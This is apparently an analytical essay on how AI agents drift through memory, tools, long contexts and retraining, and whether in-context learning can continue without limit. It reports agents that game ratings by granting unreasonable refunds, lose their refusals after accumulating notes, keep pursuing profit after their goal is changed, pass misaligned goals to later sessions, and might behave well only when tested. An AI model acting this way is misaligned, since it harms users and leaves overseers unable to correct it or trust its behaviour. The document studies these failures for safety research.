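| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| Grok 4 | – | 27.2% | 10.8% |

The models' actions changed too. After debate, GPT-5 switched sides 40.6% of the time when asked to complete a task with tools that implied a political or moral stance.

These figures overstate how far the models moved in any one direction. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its answers after reading, but its net movement was only about seven points towards conservative positions after conservative texts and one point towards progressive positions after progressive ones, so many of the changes must have cancelled out. Changing one's mind after hearing a good argument isn't a fault, but the models were probably responding to more than arguments about the topic, because hiding the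 sentences most relevant to each question did not consistently reduce the shift.

Geng and colleagues measured opinions immediately afterwards and did not test how long the changes lasted. In a model with fixed weights and no saved notes, a reset would remove these changes completely.

### Agents that lose the thread

Agents can also become less capable during an episode without adopting any new goal. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had a "meltdown" in some runs and rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly related to the context window filling up.

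*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) documents agents acting on outdated facts even when the correction is in their context. Compaction can also erase constraints without warning, according to *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), so an agent may break a rule because the summary left it out. Restarting the agent with its original instructions would restore the rule but also discard its progress.

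### Drift through memory and tools

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that learn from their own work. In one experiment, an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B solved ordinary software problems over three rounds and summarised the strategies that worked. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its context and its weights unchanged, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

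Another experiment followed a simulated customer service agent for 100 rounds. The agent behaved safely until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. According to its logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. The researchers tested the agent only once every ten rounds, with ten requests each time, so the timing is approximate and the collapse may have been less abrupt than it looked.

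The researchers also gave seven models hand-written histories in which a harmful shortcut had earned good feedback, such as reassuring medical patients instead of sending them for help. Even leading models of the time, including GPT-5, followed the shortcut in more than 60% of cases. Since the researchers wrote the histories to make the shortcut tempting, this rate is a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use. But none of the models followed the shortcut without the histories, which supports part of the reset argument.

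Saved tools and procedures can have similar effects. When agents wrote a tool for a harmless task and could later reuse it in a riskier one, they acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. In another test, a program searched for the best sequence of steps for writing code and selected one that made three attempts and combined them. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, apparently because the combining step favoured the most detailed answer.

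A harmless preference stored in a model's memory can affect unrelated tasks. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored traits such as thriftiness or impatience in the memories of eight models and tested them on tasks where those traits should not have mattered. The models chose worse settings for their tools at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 when the memories were neutral. The researchers had refined the tasks to expose this problem. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) found medium to large changes in how models reasoned about open-ended questions when the models had stored information about the user.

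In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found that later sessions could take up an unwanted goal that the first agent had left in memory, sometimes after 100 unrelated sessions. This never happened in control runs where the first agent had no such goal.

Memory changes the arithmetic of rare mistakes. Suppose that one episode in a thousand leaves a harmful rule in an agent's memory and that nobody removes it. The chance that the memory contains at least one such rule after n episodes is

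1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is about 10% after 100 episodes and 63% after 1,000. If the agent starts afresh each time, the chance of picking up a harmful rule stays at 0.1% per episode however long the agent has been in use.

Replacing the model doesn't necessarily clear the memory either. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) points out that two models may interpret the same stored memory differently. A developer can therefore test a new model thoroughly and still not know how it will behave with the memory already stored for a customer.

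### When conversations become training data

A conversation can still affect a model's successor after the context is reset, if the developer trains on it. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) discusses this slower feedback loop in robots. Developers retrain robots' control models on new data and user feedback, and each update can weaken a safe behaviour without anyone noticing until something goes wrong.

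The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant that gradually refuses fewer requests. Some users who object to its refusals are security professionals with legitimate reasons for asking. A model that learns from user satisfaction may learn that people who object usually deserve help, and so give way more easily to everyone. The example concerns a model that updates continuously, but periodic training on the same feedback could have the same result.

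Shao and colleagues found some evidence that training on apparently harmless material can reduce safety. They tested models that had improved by inventing coding problems and solving them. All of the models became less safe, and one that they tested every ten steps did so gradually over 200 steps of training. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Most of the models were small, and a large developer would normally mix in more safety training from the start.

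A reset does not protect against drift caused by changes to the weights, because the system restarts with the changed weights. The developer can still test each version before releasing it and keep the previous one in case the new one has problems.

### Whether values have changed

Most of these studies measure behaviour, which can change because a system's values have changed or because it has become better or worse at something. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) separates drift in stored facts, skills and goals, but a single test result often fits more than one.

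For example, several of the models that Menon and colleagues tested as investment agents correctly identified their new goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the stocks they already held. The researchers count this as goal drift because the instructions also covered existing holdings, but it looks at least as much like a failure to carry out a plan. GPT-5 mini made this kind of mistake under vaguer instructions and consistently followed the goal under clearer ones, so the vaguer wording probably caused its mistakes.

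The refund agent may have been aiming for high ratings all along and learned a bad way to get them. The coding agent that stopped refusing is harder to interpret. Its notes may have led it to give less weight to harm, or to classify every request as another programming exercise.

Evidence that a system's values have changed would have to show that it understands the original goal, can pursue it, and still favours a different one across unrelated tasks. Neither a drop in test scores nor steady scores would settle whether this has happened. Ability can also drift while values stay the same. A coding assistant that learns from security researchers may become much better at finding vulnerabilities without becoming any more willing to exploit them, but it would still be more dangerous if someone malicious used it.

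The two kinds of drift are not fully independent. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025) argues that new beliefs can alter what a system's existing values lead it to do. One of its examples is an agent that comes to believe that AI agents are a type of person. If the agent was trained to care about people, it might then act quite differently without any change to that training.

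### Lost corrections and repeated flaws

A reset erases good changes along with bad ones. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an assistant that makes the same mistake on a company's code after someone has corrected it a hundred times. Herd argues that better written instructions only partly solve this problem, because almost every job has exceptions that people learn by doing it.

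Resets also keep every copy of a model the same, including its flaws. If a model handles a million episodes a day and a flaw appears in one out of 10,000, it will appear about 100 times a day until the developer fixes it. One child's bad habit affects the people around that child, and other children develop different bad habits. But a developer who finds the flaw can correct every copy at once, which no parent or teacher can do.

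In a long episode, the accumulated context can make an agent harder to correct. Menon and colleagues changed an agent's official goal from profit to lower emissions after 15 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Starting again with the new instructions would presumably have solved the problem, but it would also have erased everything else in the context.

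### Two views of continual learning

Researchers disagree about whether to build systems that keep learning after release. At present, a model's weights don't change after its safety training and tests, so developers make the last changes to them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that continual learning would end this advantage. Developers choose training tasks partly to avoid teaching bad habits, but nobody chooses a deployed system's tasks with that in mind. The post compares this to people who become less honest about how they spend their time when their employers reward them for billable hours.

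It also expects systems to reflect on their goals when those goals conflict, and a system with memory could keep its conclusions and share them with other copies. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* raises the possibility that an AI whose values were acceptable at release could become consistently deceptive through updates to its long-term memory. Safety training might also wear off by accident, and *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) adds that malicious users could wear it down deliberately. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, notes that biases a developer had removed might return through use. These are mostly predictions, since language models still largely lack the ability to learn continually, as *angles of attack for continual learning safety* acknowledges.

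One argument for letting deployed systems keep learning is that the world changes even if the model doesn't. *Position* (2026), which makes this case for reinforcement learning systems, says that a fixed system either becomes unsafe as conditions change or needs people to intervene. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* says that developers could also correct problems faster, by retraining a system straight away if it behaved badly in a situation they had not foreseen.

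Raising a child works somewhat like this. Parents can't prepare a child for everything in advance, so they correct mistakes as they happen, and the corrections work because the child remembers them. But parents see much of what a young child does, and the child gains independence slowly, while a deployed system may work unobserved for thousands of customers from its first day. The post also cautions that a method that teaches new skills well may not teach values equally well.

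*Position* makes the choice look starker than it is. Developers can also release a fixed model, collect its mistakes, and test a corrected version before replacing it. This is slower than continual learning, but people stay in control of what changes. The risks also depend on the kind of learning, and are greatest when a system can move arbitrarily far from its tested version through changes that nobody can read. Written notes with a length limit would allow many corrections to last, and people could inspect or delete the notes. However, an agent can easily copy text to other agents.

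### What testers would have to do differently

Chan points out in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* that many methods for evaluating AI assume a single model that doesn't change. If notes, tools and long histories affect behaviour, testers need to examine the whole system as it will be after weeks of use. They could test the same agent with an empty memory and a full one to see how much the memory contributes. They could also have the agent take over a weaker agent's work, as Menon and colleagues did, and repeat the tests whenever a new model inherits old notes.

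Producing a realistic memory before release is difficult. A tester can generate months' worth of notes, but *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that they would not reproduce the long chains of cause and effect that build up in real use. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) therefore argues for continuing to audit systems after release.

Testers would need to check often and with enough cases. The refund agent would have passed a test at round 50. Ten safe answers out of ten are also weak reassurance, because an agent that fails a quarter of the time will still pass such a test about once in 18 attempts:

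0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056

After 300 safe answers in a row, testers could be about 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1% for the kinds of request they had tried.

If the weights also change, developers would need the controls they already use for software. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends tracking versions, updating the model offline, and releasing it only after it passes tests of both new and old skills. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a system may move from its tested state, re-evaluating it whenever it exceeds those limits, and logging what it has learned. It admits that none of these methods is fully developed, and there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two versions of a model's values.

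Testing could also influence a system that never stops learning, since the system might learn to recognise tests and behave well only during them. Testers can reduce this risk by testing a copy of the system, including its current memory, and then deleting the copy.

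## Whether learning in context can go on without limit

It isn't obvious that a model with fixed weights could keep learning without limit. It might improve for a day, or over a hundred tasks, and then level off. People can go on learning for decades, and societies for much longer. A system that never stopped learning would be hard to test.

### Novel and learnable

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) defines a system as open-ended for an observer if its output stays both novel and learnable. Output is novel if, however much the observer has seen, something even harder to predict will eventually appear. It is learnable if seeing more of the past output makes later output easier to predict.

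For example, suppose that the output is a child's speech and the observer is a relative. Let error(a, b) be how badly the relative, having listened to the child up to age a, predicts what the child will say at age b. The child's speech is novel and learnable if, for instance,

error(2, 5) > error(2, 3)

error(4, 5) < error(2, 5)

A relative who last saw a child at two will find the child more surprising at five than at three, which illustrates novelty. Another relative, who kept visiting until the child was four, will be less surprised by the five-year-old than the first relative is, and this illustrates learnability.

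A television showing static fails the first condition, because viewers have nothing left to learn once they realise that the picture is random. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the second, because the old channels don't help viewers predict the next one.

The result also depends on the observer. A linguist who has studied hundreds of English-speaking children knows where a child's learning of English will lead, and could predict most of the grammar that amazes the relative.

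Strictly, the definition requires novelty to continue forever, which rules out any single human life. Hughes and colleagues therefore also describe systems that are open-ended up to some time horizon. They put the horizon of AdA, DeepMind's agent for simulated rooms, at about a month of training. After that, new abilities became rarer because the simulated world's richness and the network's size were limited. AdA's weights were changing throughout that month, so changing weights don't guarantee that a system will keep learning.

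Forgetting can also end the process. Someone reading ever harder Wikipedia articles will keep finding new material, but will eventually forget the earlier articles. A reader who no longer remembers what a derivative is will struggle with an article on the chain rule. Hughes and colleagues suggest that human technology has avoided this limit because people compress what they know into forms that a whole society can maintain.

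### A grammar that the older signers lacked

Children, too, sometimes produce a language that would surprise a linguist. Until the late 1970s, most deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another and communicated with their families through homemade gestures. Then a new school in Managua brought many deaf children together. The teachers focused on spoken Spanish, with little success, but the children began to sign to each other. Each year new children arrived and learned from those already there.

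In 2004 Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek compared signers who had joined this community at different times. They asked them to describe a cartoon in which a cat that has swallowed a bowling ball rolls down a steep street. The gestures of hearing Nicaraguans showed the rolling and the descent in a single movement. The first group of deaf signers mostly did the same. Those who had arrived later, as young children, usually made one sign for rolling and another for going down.

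The cat rolled and moved down at the same time, but separate signs for the two can go into new combinations, so a signer can describe something rolling upwards or sliding down without inventing a new gesture. The younger children had turned a kind of mime into something more like grammar. The first group were adults by the time of the study and still mostly signed in the older way.

Successive groups of children produced this change, not any single learner. Each child started without a language, and what they learned stayed in their own brain, but each group reorganised the signs it received and passed them on. This is encouraging for a model that starts afresh every time and inherits only text. Unlike such a model, though, each child spent years being changed by the language before passing it on.

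### Reasons to expect a ceiling

The simplest argument for a limit is that the context window is finite. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, points out that a model with a bounded window and no randomness is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. If such a model runs on its own output for long enough, it must return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on.

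For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million, the number of possible full contexts is

100,000^1,000,000 = 10^5,000,000

Learning in context is limited less by the number of possible contexts, which no model will ever exhaust, than by how much each one can hold. Each token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, so a million tokens hold at most 17 million bits, or about two megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for GPT-3's weights. Everything new a model learns in an episode must fit into the equivalent of a few long books, and its effective context length is often shorter than the full window.

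Byrnes raised a different objection in reply to Pope's post on the sharp left turn. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, also kept improving the longer it trained. Byrnes argued that the language models of 2023 had nothing comparable, because people could do clever things with the context window but didn't know how to keep improving the weights without limit.

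He thinks the difference between weights and context matters because some knowledge takes time to build. A person couldn't gain a deep understanding of chemistry from scratch in ten minutes, whatever they saw or heard, and neither could many copies of that person working together. After a week's work on a problem, a researcher is permanently better at thinking about it, while a model only has a longer context.

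Pope partly agrees. He doubts that in-context learning alone could produce an explosion in general intelligence, because a model that only samples from what it learned in training can't update itself on a new field. He and Byrnes disagree mainly about what would happen if someone fixed this. Byrnes expects that developers will eventually find a way for such systems to learn autonomously, and that progress could then be very fast. Pope expects no such jump, because developers put far more computation into training than into any learning that happens during use, so even saving everything learned during use would add comparatively little.

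Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objects to the idea of a separate training phase. "All learning is continual. It's not a special phase," he says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed, his former student, argue for what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's picture of it can only be approximate. The agent therefore has to keep revising that picture from its own experience. Sutton and Javed have a stake in the argument, because they have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that learn this way.

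The hypothesis is plausible, but it doesn't by itself show that the revisions have to be made in the weights. An agent that corrects its notes every evening is also revising an approximation. To rule out notes as an alternative, Sutton would also need to claim that much of what experience teaches can't be written down, which is true of riding a bicycle but less clearly true of mathematics.

### A fixed network with unlimited paper

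Schuurmans also got around the finite context window by connecting a Google model with 540 billion weights to an external memory that could grow as needed. He showed that, without any change to the weights, the combination could simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program given enough time and memory.

The machine he chose has a tape of 0s and 1s, a head that reads one square at a time, and 15 internal states, A to O. In state A, for example, the rule is

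- if the square contains 0, leave it as 0, move right and go to state B
- if the square contains 1, leave it as 1, move right and stay in state A

At each step, a simple program fetched the prompt for the current state and inserted the symbol on the current square. The model worked out which half of the rule applied, and the program saved the model's answer. There are at most 30 combinations of state and symbol, so Schuurmans could check that the model handled every one correctly. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) extends the result to models without external memory, which work only from their own growing output.

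A fixed network with enough paper therefore has no limit, in principle, on what it can compute. As far as anyone knows, the basic rules by which experience changes the connections between brain cells also stay much the same throughout adult life. If a fixed learning procedure can take a person from algebra to original research, a fixed core can't be what stops a model.

Neither argument shows that a model will keep learning in practice. A laptop with no software is also universal, but it can't play chess until someone supplies a program. In his experiment, Schuurmans wrote the program, and the model only looked up what to do next. A model that learns has to find the program itself, and being able to run any program doesn't help it find a good one.

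Errors are another problem. If a model makes a mistake on average once in a million steps, it has about a 37% chance of getting through a million steps without one. Checking its work helps only where the model can recognise a mistake.

The comparison with the brain also leaves out how much can change in each. The brain's fixed rules act on roughly a hundred trillion connections, while the model's fixed weights act on a couple of megabytes of context, plus whatever notes it can find and reread. Although the notes can grow without limit, the model can consider only a limited amount at one time.

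### New mathematics

By late 2026 there was better evidence than thought experiments. In October, OpenAI released AI-written papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that, for certain puzzles made of many simple conditions, it is NP-hard to distinguish those in which almost all the conditions can hold at once from those in which hardly any can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method.

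The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years, and *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes her first reactions to the AI's proof. Earlier attempts relied on known codes, which store information redundantly so that a few random checks can detect errors. Moshkovitz says the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", which is built recursively and is unlike the two that specialists would have expected.

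This is strong evidence of novelty, since few observers were better placed to predict what a proof would look like. The result is also hard to describe as retrieval of a known task. Other results in the release look more like new arrangements of known parts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that a major paper on the Riemann zeta function, which governs the distribution of prime numbers, describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

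At first it was less certain whether the new proofs were learnable. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that people apparently understood almost none of them yet. Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that she needed an AI model's help to read it, but she also thought mathematicians had a lot to learn from it. Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, a system whose proofs people could never learn from would not be open-ended for people, however many theorems it proved, though it might still be open-ended for another AI.

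Some of the results built on others, so they form a sequence, which a single proof does not, however original it is. One paper in the release shows that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. According to Leech and colleagues, that result depends on two other new results from the same release. Someone or something had to bring those two results into the later proof, as a mathematician does by reading a colleague's paper.

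Mathematics is especially well suited to this kind of progress. A learner can improve without a teacher if it can tell its good attempts from its bad ones, and a proof is usually much easier to check than to find. OpenAI and others also translate proofs into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report similarly fast progress on other tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They measure a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, and the figure has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

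The same researchers, at the evaluation organisation METR, found models weaker at tasks where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If learning does go on without limit anywhere, it will probably happen first where mistakes are easy to detect.

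A time horizon of 27 hours refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long a model spends learning. A person might spend the first ten hours learning an unfamiliar program, while a model may read it in minutes and already know the programming language better than the person does. The doubling of time horizons comes from comparing successive models, each with new weights, so it isn't evidence that any one model would keep improving if it ran for longer.

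### What the model learned during the run

An AI discovery could come from what the model learned in training, from what it worked out during the run, or from both. The laboratories have disclosed a few relevant facts. OpenAI's model at least partly solved 372 of about 4,000 problems that the company gave it. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between one million and 20 million tokens per result. At the upper end, the work would not fit in a million-token window, so the system would have had to summarise or discard some of it.

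OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem a month earlier took far more. The problem asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they can. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, its agents found the proof after working for about 88 hours, sending each other 2.7 million messages, and writing about 130 billion tokens.

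This closely resembles Byrnes's example of mathematicians in a locked building. The agents started without a solution and found one in less than four days. No single context could have held more than a tiny part of the work, so they must have depended on passing results to one another. They gained a proof, but nothing suggests that any of them became a better mathematician, as the people in Byrnes's example would.

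The model they used had also only just begun training. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* gives 28 August as the start of training, and the agents began work around 1 September. By 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 other open problems. If its training continued during those weeks, the later results came from different weights than the earlier ones, and some of the progress was due to training.

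It is hard to say what the model had already learned. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on related problems for almost a year, partly with OpenAI's products. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents saw none of their work before publication, and that the proofs differ significantly. It thinks anonymised data from the mathematicians' sessions is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but can't rule it out.

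For the October release, OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. Leech and colleagues complain that these are compressed accounts, not records of the reasoning itself. Even a complete record would leave some doubt about whether the model learned anything while reasoning, because a model that writes down a new idea on page 40 may have been disposed to find it from the start. Similarly, we don't usually say that a calculator has learned something by finishing a long calculation, even if nobody could have given the answer at once.

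A direct test would repeat the comparison in *Continual Learning Bench* between systems with and without accumulated experience, but over many months of research problems. If the experienced system's lead kept growing, the system would be learning from its own discoveries. If the lead stopped growing, the point where it stopped would roughly mark the limit.

### Three different limits

The answer differs for a single episode, a chain of episodes linked by notes, and a series of retrained models.

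| | What carries over | What could stop progress | Closest human case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One episode | Everything still in the context | The size of the window and how well the model uses it | One person absorbed in one problem |
| Episodes linked by notes | Text and tools | What a reader with fixed weights can get from them | A library used by a succession of equally able newcomers |
| Successive retrained models | Text, tools and new weights | Shortages of data, computing power or ways to check results | A culture that brings up its own children |

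A model can almost certainly learn only so much in a single episode. Like a person, it acts, sees what happens and adjusts, but the person would have to complete their whole education without forming a lasting memory. Compaction can extend the episode, but each summary loses something, and the episode starts to work like a chain of notes.

Notes raise the limit a great deal. In November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used the company's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the computer-checked version is 17.4 million lines long, far more than any context window holds. A system can evidently build something much larger than it can read at once, provided each part can be checked separately and then relied on.

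*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) places models with memory partway between static systems and fully open-ended ones, which seems about right. These models accumulate knowledge as a culture does, but the model reading that knowledge is equally capable in every episode. It can inherit an idea that took a thousand episodes to develop, and can use it only if the idea can be explained within one. Compression helps, just as a better explanation lets a schoolchild learn in a week what took mathematicians centuries to work out.

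Retraining removes this restriction, since the next model can absorb its predecessors' work into its weights. This is closest to what happened in Managua, where children grew up with the signs that older children had made and learned to do things with them that the older children could not. The evidence for a ceiling is weakest here. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October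 2026* (2026).

A particular subject can still run out of open questions. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. He also notes that invariant theory thrived in the nineteenth century but became moribund after David Hilbert solved its main problems. To remain open-ended, a system would have to find new questions worth asking. That takes judgment, which METR found to be a weaker area for models. The children in Managua, by contrast, invented a grammar without anyone setting them the problem.
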